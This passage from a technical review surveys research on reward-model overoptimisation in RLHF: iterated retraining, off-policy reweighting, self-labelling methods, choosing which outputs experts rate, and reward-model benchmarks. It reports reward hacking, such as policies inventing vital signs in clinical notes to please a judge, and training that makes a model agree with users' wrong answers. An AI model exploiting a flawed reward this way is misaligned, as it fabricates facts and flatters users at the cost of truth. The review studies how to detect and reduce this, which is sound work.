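Under this formula, going from one round to two gives half the gain of going from one to four. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the repeated rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and their gold model had 7 billion. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. Each round had four steps:

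1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model chooses the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers combine these comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones, and train a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint.
4. They choose a starting policy and train it against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

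They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They tested the policy on 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 training steps.

The most successful configuration kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy from its original version each round. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the gold score improved at any given distance from the starting policy. Most configurations gained little after the third round, which broadly agrees with the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' prediction.

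Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Average scores didn't show all of it, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy's outputs had moved beyond the kind in the latest training data, most sharply in the first round.

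### More data or a better memory?

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data, restarting the policy from its original version each time.

| Training data | Comparisons | Gold score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than after one round |
| Equal sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than latest round only |
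| Everything from all four rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

After a single round of training, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. All three methods prevented that collapse.

The latest-round model and the equal-sample model had the same amount of data, but only the equal-sample model had data from earlier policies. That data made little difference, and the difference is uncertain because computing limits left the latest-round method with only four seeds. Using four times as many comparisons from the same four rounds helped more. Most of the benefit of keeping old data may therefore come from its quantity rather than from its examples of behaviour that the policy has learned to avoid.

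Gao and colleagues' threshold makes this explanation more plausible. One round of 1,000 comparisons is below the 2,000 their reward models needed, and four rounds are above it. The threshold may be different for Wolf and colleagues' models, but in this range extra data could matter a lot, whatever its source.

However, the experiment cannot rule out a benefit from memory. The equal sample contains only about 250 comparisons from the latest policy, so the loss from having fewer new examples may offset any gain from older ones. A cleaner test, which Wolf and colleagues did not run, would train one reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy and another on 4,000 spread over all rounds.

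The gold score is also an average over ordinary prompts, so it detects rare faults poorly. If a fault that lowers an answer's score by five points returns in 1% of answers, the average falls by only 0.05. The latest-round method did not produce the general relapse that was possible in the worst case under the earlier arithmetic on vanishing evidence, but it could still have let particular faults return without visibly lowering the average.

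Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping old reward models instead of old data. They averaged the scores of all the models trained so far, averaged the models' parameters, or took the lowest of the scores. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using only the newest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to keeping all the data.

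Taking the lowest score across models helps guard against forgotten penalties, because one old model that still penalises a fault is enough to keep the score down. But it also keeps scores low for good outputs that an early model underrated, even if every later model rates them correctly.

### When retraining settles on a wrong answer

Wolf and colleagues connect repeated retraining to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later face. They call a reward model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outputs of the policy trained on it, so that retraining on new data from that policy would return the same model. Known conditions guarantee that repeated retraining reaches a stable model. One condition is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, and policy training generally does not meet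 it.

A stable reward model can still be wrong, because new samples do not correct a low score for good outputs that the policy never writes.

### Continuing from an overoptimised policy

Restarting the policy every round throws away earlier training, so Wolf and colleagues tested two alternatives. One was to continue training the latest policy, and the other was to start from a blend of the latest policy's parameters and those it had at the start of the previous round.

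Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite new labels. A policy that restarted each round, with reward-model data sampled in the same way, kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that long training had made the policy's outputs less varied.

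Low variety would also harm the reward model. If both answers to a prompt contain the same fault, the gold model's choice between them gives the reward model little information about that fault. Comparing either with an answer that lacks the fault would give more, but the policy no longer produces such answers.

The blended policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover with blending. Blending worked better with the larger reward model, perhaps because the early damage was smaller.

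Gao and colleagues also assumed that each round continues from the last, but they divided a fixed distance into short steps. Wolf and colleagues gave every round a full 6,000 training steps, enough to overoptimise before the next batch of labels arrived. Wolf and colleagues' result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' prediction, and suggests that a developer who continues from the latest policy needs to stop each round early.

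### Reweighting the old labels

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model between rounds without paying for new labels. Their method is similar to the reweighting that lenders use.

The reward model learns from pairs of outputs sampled from the starting policy $\pi_1$. After some training, the current policy $\pi_i$ writes differently. The method gives each old pair, with chosen output $y_c$ and losing output $y_l$, the weight

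$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

A pair counts four times as much if training has made both outputs twice as likely, and a quarter as much if it has made both half as likely. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the reward model that best fits human choices between outputs of the current policy. As with a scorecard, the weighting matters when the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere.

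The full procedure is:

1. Sample pairs from the starting policy, label them and train a reward model.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples against that reward model.
3. Calculate the weight of every labelled pair under the new policy and train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. Measure the KL penalty from the new policy instead of the original one, and reset PPO's optimiser and its internal estimate of expected reward.
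5. Continue training the policy, and repeat from step 3.

Ackermann and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem in which each output was a point in a plane. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the whole reward surface. Ordinary training improved the policy at first and then made it worse. With weighted training, the reward model became accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

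They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer chatbot prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge. Their main measure was how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's output to a reference answer. For a one-billion-parameter summariser, averaged over three seeds, this win rate rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% after three rounds of the new method. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on chatbot prompts were only about three percentage points. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the data and judged the summaries, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

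The weights may have contributed little to these results. Raw weights would be unusable for text of this length. If the new policy gave each of 100 word fragments a 5% higher probability, the whole output would be about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such outputs would have a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore adjusted the formula so that the ratio could not exceed 10, then raised it to the power of 0.001. As a result, no pair could have a weight above 1.0023, and a weight would fall to one half only if the pair became about $10^{301}$ times less likely.

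A comparison on the summarisation task, with one seed, separates some of the changes.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference point | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 9 percentage points gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the typical variation between seeds in the main experiment. The third round added more, but the comparison does not show how much of that came from the weights. It also does not include retraining the reward model without weights, which would show whether retraining helps by itself.

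Moving the reference point acts partly like weakening the penalty, so Ackermann and colleagues also tried weaker penalties in ordinary PPO. These helped, but less than the full method.

### Why weights cannot replace missing labels

Language models generally meet the formal condition for weighting, that the starting policy could have produced every output the current policy produces. But the weighted loss is a sum only over the pairs that someone labelled:

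$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\ell_j$$

A weight $w_j$ can only rescale an existing term $\ell_j$, so it cannot correct for a kind of output that appears in no labelled pair. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labelled pairs, or about 557,000 outputs. A fault that occurs once in ten million outputs would have had about a 5% chance of appearing in that data, and if it did appear, the correction would depend on a single label.

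Full weights would make matters worse for behaviour that the policy has learned to avoid, because they favour outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. Suppose training makes the policy fifty times less likely to write a summary that omits a drug allergy. A pair with one such summary and one ordinary summary would then count about a fiftieth as much when the reward model is retrained. Ackermann and colleagues' nearly flat weights mostly avoid this problem, because they barely change how much the old data counts.

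### Reward models that label the policy's outputs

Existing models can also label the new outputs, which reduces the number of human labels needed. Lenders do the same when they use an old scorecard to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved. For reward models, the important question is whether such labels can correct an error the reward model already makes.

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, propose two methods, both called RLP. One adds no labels and trains the reward model's internal representations to keep what two answers to the same prompt have in common. The more successful one creates new comparisons. The trained policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and a separate language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, the method labels that group's highest-scoring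 answer as better than a random answer from outside the group. Otherwise, it skips the prompt. The bias-aware self-learning that Kozodoi and colleagues tested on loans is similarly selective about which rejected applications it labels.

The new labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator 59% of the time. When the reward model instead chose between two sampled answers by their scores, agreement was 56%. Neither figure is far above chance, so the reward model was apparently not much use for ranking the trained policy's answers.

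Lang and colleagues nevertheless report better policies. With simulated annotators, their method's win rate against answers from an older OpenAI model was 50.2%, compared with 46.8% for PPO. With human annotators, it was 57.4%, compared with 55.1%. With 805 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.8 percentage points on each figure. Ackermann and colleagues' own version of the method did worse than PPO in three of the four settings they tried, though differences between the two versions could explain part of that.

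RLP can correct some errors because most of the information in its labels comes from agreement among the policy's answers, not from the reward model. Suppose the reward model prefers summaries that omit an allergy, but only three of the policy's ten summaries do so. If the other seven agree with one another, one of them becomes the preferred answer and an omission may become the losing one, which makes the label right despite the reward model's error. The method works best before the policy has learned to exploit the error, because once training has made omission the usual behaviour, the largest group will consist of omissions and the new labels will reinforce the mistake.

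### SAVE and the reward model's own scores

SAVE, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, introduced, relies more directly on the reward model. The reward model has an extra output, $V(x)$, which estimates the average score of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. The policy writes 16 answers, and SAVE calculates for each

$$a(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

It discards answers with $a$ near zero, labels the rest good or bad by the sign of $a$, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups from $V(x)$. It then trains the policy on the updated scores and repeats the cycle with new answers.

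The reward model's average accuracy on six public benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. It reached 76.4% with further training on existing preference data, and 76.5% with SAVE using a fixed policy. Policies trained on the improved reward model also did better in tests judged by a language model. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. Wang and colleagues did not test the results with people.

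Simpler ways of using the model's own scores failed. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one left average accuracy almost unchanged. In one example, this method trained the reward model to prefer one of two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Replacing the learned estimate $V(x)$ with the average score of the sampled answers reduced accuracy to about 69%.

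An example shows how SAVE handles an existing error. Suppose $V(x)$ is 1, an accurate summary scores 2, and a summary with made-up detail scores 3. Both scores are above $V(x)$, so SAVE treats both summaries as good. Its loss narrows the gap between them, which helps a little, but the loss is lowest when both have the same score far above $V(x)$. SAVE never pushes the summary with made-up detail below $V(x)$. If a summary that usefully points out a contradiction scores −1, SAVE treats it as bad and lowers its score further.

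The benchmark gains could still be real. If a reward model is right about most answers of some kind and wrong about a few, training on the majority may correct the exceptions, because the model uses shared features to score them all. When an error affects every answer of a certain kind, there is no correct majority to train on. Wang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that policy training finds useful examples for SAVE, but they assume that SAVE's loss rises as the policy finds more of the reward model's errors. This may not hold for a consistent error, since labels that come from the same scores will agree with it.

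A direct test would be to plant a known error in a reward model, run RLP or SAVE, and check whether the error shrinks. Neither paper reports such a test. In any case, neither method can label answers that the policy does not write, including good ones it has stopped producing.

### What a gold reward model cannot show about people

A gold reward model defines the correct score for every possible output, which makes it useful in these experiments but also limits what they can show. If the gold model gives a high score to a fluent summary with a wrong dose, the simulation counts that summary as good, and a smaller reward model that learns to score it the same way looks accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

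Simulated labels are also less noisy than human ones. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Ackermann and colleagues, the label always favored the answer with the higher gold score, however small the difference. Human raters disagree with one another and miss errors, and a simulation with one consistent judge cannot show how many extra labels those problems would require.

The gold model and the smaller reward models may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models can be substantially correlated, in which case a simulation would understate the overoptimisation that would occur with human judges.

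The gold model is itself a reward model trained on a limited set of rated outputs, so its scores are extrapolations when a policy starts to write in a way those outputs don't cover. Simulations can therefore compare training methods under a fixed definition of quality, but finding out whether people would approve of an unfamiliar output requires obtaining it and showing it to a person.

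## Experiments on which outputs people should rate

A developer who can afford only a few expert labels must choose which outputs the experts rate. Several research groups have studied this choice by varying which outputs receive trusted labels, correcting a reward model with those labels, and training a policy on the corrected model. In nearly all of these experiments, a stronger AI model provides the labels instead of an expert, so the experiments share the main limitation of simulations with a gold reward model.

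### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested their envelope distribution, which favours outputs that training could make common, on clinical notes. The policy, a small language model (Qwen3-4B), wrote each note from the transcript of a doctor's appointment. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, acted as the reward model and scored the note on nine elements, such as the vital signs, the examination and the treatment plan, with a maximum of two points for each.

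The judge rewarded notes for documenting vital signs, even when the transcript didn't contain them. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs look completely normal. The note gives a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings, and the judge scored it 18 out of 18.

The researchers corrected the judge in four steps:

1. They chose eight notes, one from each of eight appointments, drawing them either from the starting policy or from the envelope.
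2. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for a physician, rated each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counted its invented vital signs.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol compared these ratings with the judge's scores and rewrote the judge's rubric, its written scoring instructions, to fix the disagreements.
4. The judge used the new rubric to grade 256 notes from the starting policy. These grades supplied 32 comparisons, which the researchers used to train the policy with DPO.

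They repeated the procedure with three random seeds and tested the policies on 16 other appointments.

| Training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs: on-policy labels | Envelope labels | Quality: on-policy labels | Envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | .651 | .651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | .663 | .659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | .589 | .666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | .563 | .658 |

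After 32 updates the two rubrics had produced equally good policies, so a short trial run would not have exposed the problem.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The starting rate of 1.6% is one note in 64, and a single seed produced 26 of the 38 bad notes behind the 19.8% figure. The 95% interval for the difference after 128 updates runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points. In two further runs, the researchers reused the labelled notes and rubrics from one seed and repeated only the policy training, for 64 updates. Severe fabrications appeared in 10 of 128 notes with the envelope rubric and 15 of 128 with the on-policy rubric, a much smaller gap.

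An earlier version of the experiment, with older models and a single seed, gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the reference and the editor, and rated 1,600 notes from each policy. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% before training to 22.1% after training with the uncorrected judge. It was 17.4% with on-policy labels and 0.2% with envelope labels.

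Two of the rewritten rubrics suggest why on-policy labels failed. Both prohibit rewarding invented findings, but the on-policy rubric gives zero for vital signs when a note contains none and generally deducts only one of the two points for a false claim. A note that invents readings can therefore still outscore an honest note that leaves them out. The envelope rubric instead gives zero for any invented set of readings. If 1.6% of the starting policy's notes contain such a set, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including one, so the editor would usually have no example showing how badly the judge scored them.

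### A flattery task with two possible answers

In the other experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. The prompt also contained a fact that supported the correct answer, so the model was wrong just 3.1% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues told the judge to reward agreement with the user. Because each question had only two possible outputs, they could calculate the effect of training exactly from the tilt formula.

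At $\beta = 4$, training on the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on outputs from the starting policy still left the error rate at 33.5%, while using 256 labels on envelope samples brought it down to 2.1%, lower than before training.

The judge overrated one wrong answer to each of the 58 questions, and each label corrected the score of one answer. About 97% of the on-policy labels went to correct answers, which the judge already scored properly, while half of the envelope labels went to wrong ones. Once all 116 answers had labels, the error rate was 0.06% with either source. Labeling them all took an average of 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting policy.

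This task isolates the effect of sampling, but it is not a realistic labelling problem. A developer with a list of 116 possible answers could label them all with fewer than half the labels needed for 256 random draws.

The choice of labels matters more when the developer trains harder. Using 64 labels and $\beta = 1$, the error rate was 6.2% for on-policy labels and 4.5% for envelope labels, compared with 6.4% for the uncorrected judge. At $\beta = 8$, the rates were 87%, 47% and 90%, respectively.

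### Labelling what the trained policy writes

The envelope samples in the clinical experiment were filtered outputs of a policy trained on the uncorrected judge. A simpler method is to label that policy's outputs without filtering them. Dandapanthula and colleagues tried this on the clinical notes, with 64 updates.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Severe fabrications, of 192 notes | Quality | Unsupported claims per note |
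|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 29 | .589 | 6.7 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 1 | .680 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 4 | .666 | 4.6 |

The simpler method did at least as well as the envelope. The two could not have differed much, because the researchers had set the filter to keep about 80% of the outputs, and 17 of the 24 labelled notes were the same for both methods. In the flattery task, the envelope had a lower error rate after 256 labels, 2.1% compared with 4.8% for the simpler method.

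The envelope had a much larger advantage in a simulation where the judge gave scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 to four bad outputs, each truly worth −1. As the theory predicts, labels on the trained policy's samples corrected only the most overrated output. The regret (the loss from training on a flawed reward) started at about 4.0 and was still above 3.4 after 64 of these labels, whereas envelope labels brought it below 0.2.

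However, drawing envelope samples by filtering would have taken about 13 million attempts per accepted output, even in the smallest version of this simulation. The researchers instead calculated the envelope directly, which is possible with a handful of outputs but not with language. They also propose training a separate policy to produce envelope samples, but say that nobody has yet demonstrated a scalable version for language models. The envelope is therefore hardest to use in the cases where it most clearly improves on the simpler method. For now, most of the practical benefit comes from training once on the uncorrected judge and labelling the resulting outputs.

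### Other models' answers in mathematics

These results favour labels on outputs that the starting policy rarely writes. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model worked best when they trained it on the policy's own answers, which looks like the opposite conclusion.

Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and their reward model was the much larger Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer. To train the reward model, they collected 16 answers to each problem, had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, mark each answer right or wrong, and balanced the two groups. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the reward model to reproduce the marks. One version learned from the policy's own answers, another from those of a weaker Llama model, and a third from those of the stronger Qwen3-8B. They then trained the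 policy against each version on 3,000 problems.

The table gives the policy's percentage of correct answers, averaged over five sets of competition problems. The last column leaves out the set from the 2024 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT).

| Reward model used to train the policy | All five | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-32B without extra training | 41.9 | 45.7 |
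| Trained on the weaker Llama model's answers | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the stronger Qwen3-8B's answers | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 43.4 | 45.9 |

All three trained reward models became better at judging held-out answers from the model that had supplied their training data, but only the on-policy version led to a better policy than the untrained judge did. As with scorecards, testing on cases like the training cases gave little indication of how well a reward model would perform in use.

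Much of the advantage of on-policy training comes from HMMT 2024. Without it, the lead over the untrained judge shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, and the lead over the off-policy versions shrinks from between 2 and 3 points to 1.3. The comparison has no error bars, so some of these differences may come from chance.

On-policy data also did not help a weak reward model. When Aggarwal and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, extra training on those answers lowered the policy's average from 38.8 to 37.8.

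These findings are consistent with the clinical experiment, because "off-policy" means different things in the two studies. Aggarwal and colleagues used answers from a Llama model and a larger model in the policy's own Qwen3 family, both of which may make different mistakes from the policy. Envelope samples come from a version of the policy itself, after training has made the judge's errors more common. Both studies therefore favour labelling the kind of output that the judge will score during training.

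Aggarwal and colleagues did not try labelling answers from a later version of their policy. They had less need to, because the policy got about two-thirds of the competition problems wrong before training and ordinary samples therefore contained plenty of mistakes.

### Choosing among the policy's own outputs

Active learning tries to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing the cases a model would learn most from, often those it is least sure about. Dandapanthula and colleagues list several studies that apply this to preference data, most recently *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), and say that all of them use uncertainty to guide the choice. This can miss errors that a judge makes confidently and consistently. For example, if a judge always gives full marks to notes with invented vital signs, its scores show no uncertainty that would get those notes selected for rating.

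Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested an uncertainty rule on short stories. The policy and the judge were both versions of Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.1, as the expert, wrote a critique of each story and gave it a score. To improve the judge, they put five to ten of these graded stories into its prompt, or had the expert model turn them into a rubric. They compared three ways of choosing the stories from about 100 recent ones:

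- at random
- by how much ten of the judge's scores for the same story varied, relative to their average
- by how strongly the judge and the expert disagreed about the story

Choosing by disagreement saves no expert labels, since the expert has to grade every candidate first, but it shows how much a good choice might help. Neither rule produced a higher correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's than random selection did. The correlation differed more between two prompts written from the same stories than between the averages for the selection methods. Ye and Benton did not measure the quality of policies trained with each method.

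The pool of candidates was too small to test for rare errors. An error that appears once in 10,000 stories will be in only about 1% of pools of 100, and no selection rule can find it in the rest. The result applies to choosing among ordinary outputs, where random selection seems to be good enough.

The stage of training that the outputs came from mattered more. In other experiments, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the judge on the expert's written evaluations, adding new ones as the policy changed. They then trained the starting policy again against the judge from each round. The policy improved less with the judge fine-tuned only on evaluations of the starting policy's stories than it did when trained directly on the expert's scores, but it improved as much with the judges from the next two rounds. All of these judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the starting policy's,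 but the later judges agreed better on stories the policy wrote after several hundred training steps.

This supports labelling outputs the policy produces after some training. But the later judges were also trained on more labels, so part of the gain may come from having more data, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment with repeated retraining.

### Outputs on which the policy and reward model disagree

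Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, choose outputs that the reward model scores highly although the policy finds them unlikely, or the reverse. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer $y$ gets a conflict score:

$$\left|\,\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log \pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\,\right|$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from all the answers to that prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 standard deviation below, its conflict score is 2.5. The method sends a prompt's answers for labelling when their average conflict score passes a threshold and the two models rank the answers differently.

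The formula selects unlikely answers with high rewards, which training would make more common, as with envelope sampling. Because it ignores the sign of the difference, it also selects likely answers with low rewards, which training would remove. Some of those will be good answers that the reward model underrates, and the developer can label them before they disappear.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a one-billion-parameter reward model. For the safety task, they trained the two models on different categories of harm, so the reward model had no training data for entire categories. They sampled eight answers per prompt and got labels from a stronger reward model or from GPT-4o. They then refined the small reward model and trained the policy with PPO. A gold reward model scored the results. The table uses the strictest threshold for each task.

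| Task and source of labels | No new labels | Random selection | Conflict selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, stronger reward model (lower is safer) | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Safety, GPT-4o (lower is safer) | 3.92 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness, stronger reward model (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4o (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

Conflict selection also did better than random selection of the same number of labels at the two lower thresholds in each task. Liu and colleagues report that stricter thresholds gave better policies from fewer labels, and attribute this to the conflicts being more extreme. But random selection improved in the same way. On the safety task, its score went from 2.27 at the lowest threshold to −0.64 at the highest, with fewer labels. A smaller random sample should not help that much, so something else was affecting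 the scores, perhaps variation between training runs.

The formula also uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls as answers get longer. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will therefore produce many conflicts, whether or not those answers are bad.

Ye and Benton found no benefit from selection, but they chose from only about 100 stories. Liu and colleagues screened answers from the whole training set (73,900 examples in the safety task), and their reward model had large gaps to find. Screening this many answers is practical because only the chosen ones need labels. However, screening cannot find outputs that the starting policy never produced.

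### Rubrics written from other models' answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors among high-scoring outputs matter most, because training moves the policy towards those outputs. The starting policy produces few of them, so the method takes strong answers from outside the policy and uses a language model to write a separate grading rubric for each prompt based on those answers. The paper reports that this works well for training a policy.

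Aggarwal and colleagues' evidence against using other models' answers may not apply to rubrics. Their reward model learned directly from right and wrong answers, so it could pick up habits peculiar to the models that wrote them. A rubric is supposed to keep only what makes an answer good. If one criterion is that a summary points out contradictions in the doctor's notes, the style of the example that inspired it should not matter. *Chasing the Tail* argues that rubrics should therefore generalise to outputs from other sources.

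The approach could also help with good outputs that the policy has stopped writing, since another model or a person may still write them. But the clinical and flattery experiments tested only outputs that the judge overrated.

Rubrics for individual prompts do not always work. Ye and Benton wrote them from two to six of the policy's own stories per prompt and saw almost no improvement. This may be because the examples came from the policy rather than from better writers, or because the 8-billion-parameter judge was too weak to apply the rubrics well. The results are consistent with either explanation.

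### Rare errors, label budgets and types of reward model

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how rare the errors were compared with the number of labels. If 1.6% of notes contain a severe fabrication, a developer would need about 190 on-policy notes for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight. Aggarwal and colleagues used 18,774 labelled answers. A random sample of that size would contain about 300 errors if they occurred in 1.6% of outputs, so on-policy labels would probably be enough. If the errors occurred once in 10,000 outputs, the sample would contain only about two, and targeted sampling would again be worthwhile.

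How far the reward model generalises from each label also matters. In the flattery task, even the envelope needed hundreds of draws. In the clinical task, however, the editor turned a few examples of invented readings into a rule that applied to every note.

That works for a fault that can be described in a sentence, but the quality of a story is harder to put into rules. When Ye and Benton used rubrics for the whole story task, they achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement, with little gain after the first revision. Fine-tuning the judge on thousands of written evaluations achieved 80% to 100%.

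The form of the expert's feedback also had a large effect. Ye and Benton trained another version of the story judge on the same number of stories, but gave it only the expert's numerical scores. Policies began to overoptimise against it within 200 steps in every round, even though each round included new on-policy labels. The judge that learned from the written evaluations was much more robust. A developer who already pays an expert to read an output may therefore gain more by asking for the reasons behind the score than by choosing the output carefully, unless the error is too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

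## Tests of reward models and of rare behaviour

Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with outputs that people or a stronger model have already ranked. They measure its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs it puts in the right order. But a benchmark's outputs come from many models, while during policy training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. High accuracy on a benchmark may therefore be poor evidence of how well the reward model will work in policy training.

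### Benchmark accuracy and the spread of scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models for the same small policy, Pythia-2.8B. The first was trained only on pairs of outputs that this policy generated. The other four used such pairs for 75%, 50%, 25% or none of their prompts, and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for the rest. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs, and its scores served as the true reward. The researchers made a sixth reward model by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

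| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Squeezed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

Of the first five reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's outputs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback but the least accurate on those outputs. A developer who chose among the five by their accuracy on UltraFeedback would therefore pick it. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind were poor at training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation.

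The last column measures how far apart the scores are. For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

or half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher. The size of the gap matters because the usual training algorithms push an output's probability up or down according to how far its score is from the policy's average. If all the likely outputs score nearly the same, the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

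The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's outputs. There were only six models, and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlations are not evidence that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

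Variance affects how fast a reward model moves the policy, but it can't be used to tell whether the policy is moving in the right direction. In the worked example where 3% of outputs are bad, the variance is 0.029 whether the reward model correctly scores those outputs −1 or wrongly scores them +1. Razin and colleagues found that some of their imperfect reward models did better than the true reward in the first couple of passes. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

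When the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, the reward model that gave the largest improvement also depended on the policy. A leaderboard that gives every user the same ranking can't reflect this.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. In a follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which scoring errors slow a policy's improvement. An output that scores below the policy's average generally loses probability, so it makes little difference whether a bad output scores −0.5 or −1. A low score does matter when it goes to one of the best outputs, such as the underrated summaries that point out a contradiction in a doctor's notes.

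Some reward errors even help training. In one simulation, the best output is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more common than the best, training on the correct scores first moves most of the probability to the mediocre output, and then progress stalls. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output −1 lets the policy move directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions in one answer. If one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, giving half credit for each could leave the model following only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both.

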